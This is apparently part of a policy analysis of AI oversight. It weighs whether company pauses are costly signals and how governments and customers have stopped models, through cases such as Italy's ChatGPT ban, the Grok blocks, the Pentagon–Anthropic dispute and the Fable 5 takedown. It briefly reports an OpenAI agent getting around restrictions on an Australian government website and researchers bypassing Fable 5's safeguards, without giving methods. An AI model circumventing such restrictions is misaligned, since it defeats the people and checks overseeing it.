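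### Costly signals or good publicity?

Economists call an act a costly signal if it is worthwhile for someone who has a certain quality but not for someone who is pretending to have it. Whether a delay signals that a company is serious about safety therefore depends on whether the delay would be worth making for publicity alone. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be serious about safety or concerned only with its image, and that a serious company would delay a run like Anthropic's 90% of the time. If an image-conscious company would do so 10% of the time, the delay should raise the observer's belief that the company is serious from 50% to 90%. If an image-conscious company would do so 60% of the time, the belief should rise only to 60%.

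There is a good case that Anthropic would not fake the delay. It gave up time in a close race while OpenAI and Google kept releasing models, and it moved more than 100 skilled people off the work that keeps it ahead. The staff transfer is the most convincing evidence, because employees would notice if it were fake. One reader of StanislavKrym's post argued similarly that Amodei had announced the delay so publicly that someone would expose the company if it secretly carried on.

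Others doubt that Anthropic lost much. Another reader asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't check this without knowing when the run would otherwise have begun. OpenAI had also lost time to its own safety problems in the autumn, so Anthropic fell less far behind than it would have against a rival at full speed. Anthropic has also sped up enough to absorb some delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works twice as fast but loses six full weeks still gets about 1.8 times as much done as the year before.

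Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, adding about $190 billion to its market value. 정 (2026), in the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, mentions the view that the safety measures raised trust in the company, but also says that buyers were probably looking for a bargain after the shares fell below their offer price. Other AI shares rose that day too. The rise therefore doesn't show that the delay was profitable, but it weakens any claim that the delay was a great financial sacrifice.

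A pause can also suit a company that is already selling a successful product. When Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option of pausing AI development, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this "pretty convenient", because Anthropic's revenue would continue while its competitors paused. That criticism applies much less to a delay that binds only Anthropic than to an industry-wide pause. Nolan saw the summer pauses as partly a contest between the two companies to look more attentive to safety before they sold shares to the public, without slowing so much that customers left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

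On balance, these stops are evidence that AI companies will accept some losses for safety, and they show that competition does not make every stop impossible. OpenAI abandoned a run, both companies moved people or computing away from making their models more capable, and each stopped more than once.

It is much less clear that either company would accept a long stop. The halts of known length lasted between about one and six weeks, and a company with a three-month lead could make any of them and still be ahead. In a six-month stop, it would probably fall behind, lose customers and have trouble paying for the computing it had ordered. The short halts are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop for long enough to lose its lead. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no test result that would convince it. In February,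 the company had also dropped its earlier pledge to pause, and its new wait is voluntary and lasts only 14 days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of such ad hoc decisions. A better test will come in January, if Anthropic finds that its safeguards aren't ready and its rivals have moved ahead.

The pauses are even weaker evidence of whether an outsider could force a stop. Each company chose when to pause, what to pause and the conditions for restarting, and could keep selling its most profitable products. A regulator would often have to act against a developer that disagreed about the danger. The pauses do help the regulator in one way, because a developer that has chosen to stop training for several weeks can't easily claim that an order to do the same would ruin it. But the regulator also needs to know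 that something has gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, and the Australian authorities did not hear about it until September.

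## Governments and customers that stopped AI companies

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there the same day. A data breach earlier that month had affected some users' conversations and payment details. Among other objections, the Garante said OpenAI had not told people enough about how it used their data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

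In its notice of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to be more open about its use of data, respect the rights of both users and non-users, and establish a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI published more about its training, added a form for objecting to it and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

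Italy lost little when ChatGPT was blocked, since the product was four months old and no public service depended on it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get round the block. The Garante is independent of the government, so it could ignore Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, when he called the order disproportionate.

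### The blocks on Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Malaysia blocked it a day later. Its regulator had sent two notices to X, the social network that carries Grok, and judged the replies inadequate. They were the first two countries to block Grok, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026), and the Philippines followed.

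Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok on 23 January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February (The Biggish's *Indonesia lifts Grok ban conditionally*). Tech Digest's *Indonesia reinstates Musk's Grok chatbot under strict supervision* reports that Indonesia acted after X committed in writing to specific steps to prevent abuse. The Indonesian ministry promised to keep checking the safeguards and, according to Marketing-Interactive, to block Grok again if it found violations.

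The ministry's threat is easy to believe, because it had just carried it out and lost almost nothing. Users could switch to other chatbots, and few Indonesian voters would defend a tool for digitally undressing strangers. Britain had more to lose. Its regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and a member of the US Congress threatened to propose sanctions if Britain banned X.

But a stop that barely harms the overseer often barely harms the developer too. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia were small markets for these companies, and their demands were easy to meet. X announced limits on editing pictures of real people four days after Indonesia's block, but by then it was also under investigation in Britain and California, so the blocks were not the only pressure on it. In January 2025, the Garante ordered the developer of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The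 developer had already told the Garante that European law did not apply. The Garante's threats were as credible as in 2023, but this developer cared less about Italy.

### The Pentagon and Claude

The US Defense Department had much more to lose when it turned against Anthropic. Claude was the first leading AI model to run on the department's classified networks, under a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, which according to TechYes were fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

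In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop the exceptions. He said he would otherwise end the contract and designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to cooperate. Amodei refused, and remarked that the designation implied Claude was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied it was essential. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

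The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out. An internal memo reported by CBS News allowed longer exemptions for critical missions with no alternative. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the president's order to stop using it. Months later, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model, against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

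The phase-out and exemptions meant that the Pentagon would lose much less by carrying out its threat. It kept using the model where the need was greatest, while Anthropic's other customers had to decide immediately whether dealing with the company might endanger their own defence contracts. An overseer that depends on a model can therefore make a credible threat if it can exempt itself from most of the loss.

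Anthropic nevertheless refused. It probably preferred the punishment to complying, though it may instead have expected the Pentagon to back down. A developer that would lose 12 by complying and 10 from being stopped will refuse even if it is certain to be stopped. The contract was a small part of Anthropic's revenue, although the company told a court that the designation might cost it billions of dollars. The refusal also won it admirers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the next day.

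Other companies were more accommodating, and OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Chatham House reports that a directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The Pentagon used its power as a customer to get fewer restrictions on AI, so making such threats more credible does not necessarily make AI safer.

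The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have since ruled differently on each designation. In August a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. The second still stood in mid-November, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

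### Ninety minutes to take down Fable 5

The clearest case of a government stopping a leading model came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but with safeguards to keep it from helping hackers. Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards.

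Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the danger. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. a letter from the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them without an export licence. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei told the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the order would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

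The government made a threat, Anthropic let the deadline pass, and the government acted within three hours. It is less clear whether Anthropic meant to defy the government. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company at first refused to do anything, but a source close to Anthropic denied this (Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026)). Anthropic also had reasons to doubt that the government would stop it. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, and an executive order issued ten days earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

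The order embarrassed the government because the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, while the administration was promoting exports of American AI. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's legal powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the government's legal theory novel, because the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export.

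Still, the loss was much smaller than it would have been a year later. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few organisations could yet depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. On 26 June the government also let a group of American organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, which made it easier to keep Fable 5 offline.

The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. Anthropic had sent engineers to Washington, where the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main tester of AI models, rejected its first fixes as inadequate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models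 and a share of its computing power for testing. These were real concessions, but several news outlets thought that criticism from industry and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals had also weakened the government's resolve, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

The stop may have been a mistake. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, thought the response was far out of proportion. However, officials said they had run their own tests. A bypass also matters more in a model that can do more once its safeguards fail. The government has not published its evidence. A Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had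 not formally reviewed the order, and that none was required to (S&P Global (2026)).

### OpenAI's turn

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and did not want it to become the normal way to release models. It released the models fully on 9 July, after more government testing. A White House official insisted that OpenAI had not needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

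After the government stopped one developer, despite some harm to its own interests, OpenAI complied with a mere request, as the theory of reputation predicts. One person told Axios after the Fable order that companies "will not screw with the White House". But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had already shown officials its plans and the delay lasted only 13 days.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), warned that the stop could also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Developers could not easily tell what would bring on another stop, which made it hard to comply. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration's framework for new models was still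 unpublished in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

| Case | Overseer's loss | Developer's loss | Was a threat called? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Small | Four weeks without Italian users | No | Clearer privacy information, a way to object, an age check |
| Grok in Southeast Asia, 2026 | Small | About three weeks without Indonesian users, less in Malaysia and the Philippines | Partly, in Malaysia | Promises of safeguards, with monitoring |
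| Pentagon and Claude, 2026 | Large, but softened by a phase-out and exemptions | Federal business and some contractors | Yes | Anthropic kept its limits; OpenAI signed an agreement |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Moderate, mostly abroad | Almost three weeks without its newest public model | Yes, though Anthropic's side disputes that it refused | A new filter, more government testing |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Small | 13 days of restricted sales | No | A staggered release |

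The government carried out its threat in both cases where the threat was clearly tested, which counts against the view that governments never accept a loss to stop an AI company. Neither case tells us much about whether an overseer would stop a project for safety reasons when stopping would hurt the overseer badly. The Pentagon was not trying to make Claude safer, and the Commerce Department acted before many people relied on Fable 5. The administration had also been feuding with Anthropic for months. If hostility to the company made these stops easier, developers on better terms with the government have less to fear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or dislike of Anthropic motivated the June order.

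### What European and state laws allow

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for milder measures, and may first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, and there is no public sign that it has used them to take a model off the market.

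Such a stop would hurt Europe economically, because its companies rely heavily on American models and Washington has often threatened to retaliate against European technology rules. Developers can also avoid Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 model releases by four American companies, which have sometimes released models there late or not at all. A company that can do without the European market for a few months has less reason to fear a recall. The milder measures are probably more useful for now.

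The Act also sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, but a 2026 amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Sorting emergency patients is a high-risk use, so a European regulator in the hospital case could not enforce the duties until at least December 2027. More hospitals might depend on the model by then.

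Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act expressly gives the state power to order a model off the market. Both require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, with a fine for a first violation of up to $1 million, which a company just above the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about every 18 hours.

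A developer in a close race might simply pay such a fine. The laws may do more good by producing evidence, because an incident report could give a federal agency or a big customer grounds for a stop that the state can't order.

### Making the government prove its case

Anthropic has itself asked for the federal government to have the power to stop models. In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. An independent evaluator would first test the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The proposal included protections against political favouritism. Anthropic published a matching proposal on 10 June, two days before the government stopped Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government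 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October would make the power much narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a judge.

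Critics objected that this would weaken the government's position. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. Anthropic described its proposals as sensible, but after the backlash it agreed to rewrite part of the draft, which would also have overridden some state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

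The theory gives the critics a strong argument. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of a harm of 100, the developer complied because a breach had a 50% chance of ending in a stop, above its critical probability of 27%. Suppose a court must now approve any stop, and it grants half of the overseer's requests whatever the facts. The chance of a stop falls to 25%, so the developer breaches, and the overseer's average loss rises from 0 to 17.5.

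A real court should do better than a coin toss, and the case for the draft rests on that. Suppose the government wants to block ten models, of which four are dangerous. Without a court, it makes six mistaken stops. Invented success rates show what different standards of proof might do:

| Standard of proof | Dangerous models blocked, out of 4 | Safe models blocked, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The government decides alone | 4 | 6 |
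| Moderate (90% of dangerous models, 20% of safe ones) | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Strict (50% and 5%) | 2 | 0.3 |

The moderate standard prevents almost five mistaken stops and lets through fewer than 0.5 dangerous models. The strict standard prevents only 0.9 more mistaken stops and lets through 1.6 more dangerous models. It makes sense only if a mistaken stop does nearly twice as much damage as a missed danger. It also deters less, because it gives the developer of a dangerous model an even chance of winning.

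Much therefore depends on how judges would read "imminent risk". Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects such definitions and the burden of proof to determine how useful the bill is. If a model had a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $5 billion, so a stop that cost $1 billion would be well worthwhile. A judge might block the model if the law required only a real risk of more than $1 billion in damage, but would not if the disaster had to be likely or only weeks away.

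Going to court could also make a threat more credible. A judge isn't responsible for closed wards or lost tax revenue, so the court works like the independent inspector in the hospital example. A minister also can't easily overrule it. A developer that knows the legal test can see how to pass it, as Anthropic could not on the afternoon of 12 June. But the Commerce Department would still decide whether to ask for an order, and a reluctant official could say that the proof was not strong enough, much as the American nuclear regulator's staff did over Davis-Besse.

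A law could also adapt the short emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest. The government could pause a release for two weeks on fairly weak evidence but would have to convince a judge to extend the pause, so a developer could not count on winning in court before the pause began. The government would need evaluators who could finish their work in those two weeks, and the law would need to bar a second pause based on the same evidence.

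Anthropic's draft covers the release and use of models, so it would not clearly apply to training runs, and a half-trained model is unlikely to pose an imminent risk anyway. Amodei's November essay went further and favoured blocking the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei suggested Congress could empower a federal standards centre to decide when a pause is warranted. An agency could act sooner than a court and on weaker evidence, but it would be more exposed to pressure from a White House that wanted the model or disliked the company.
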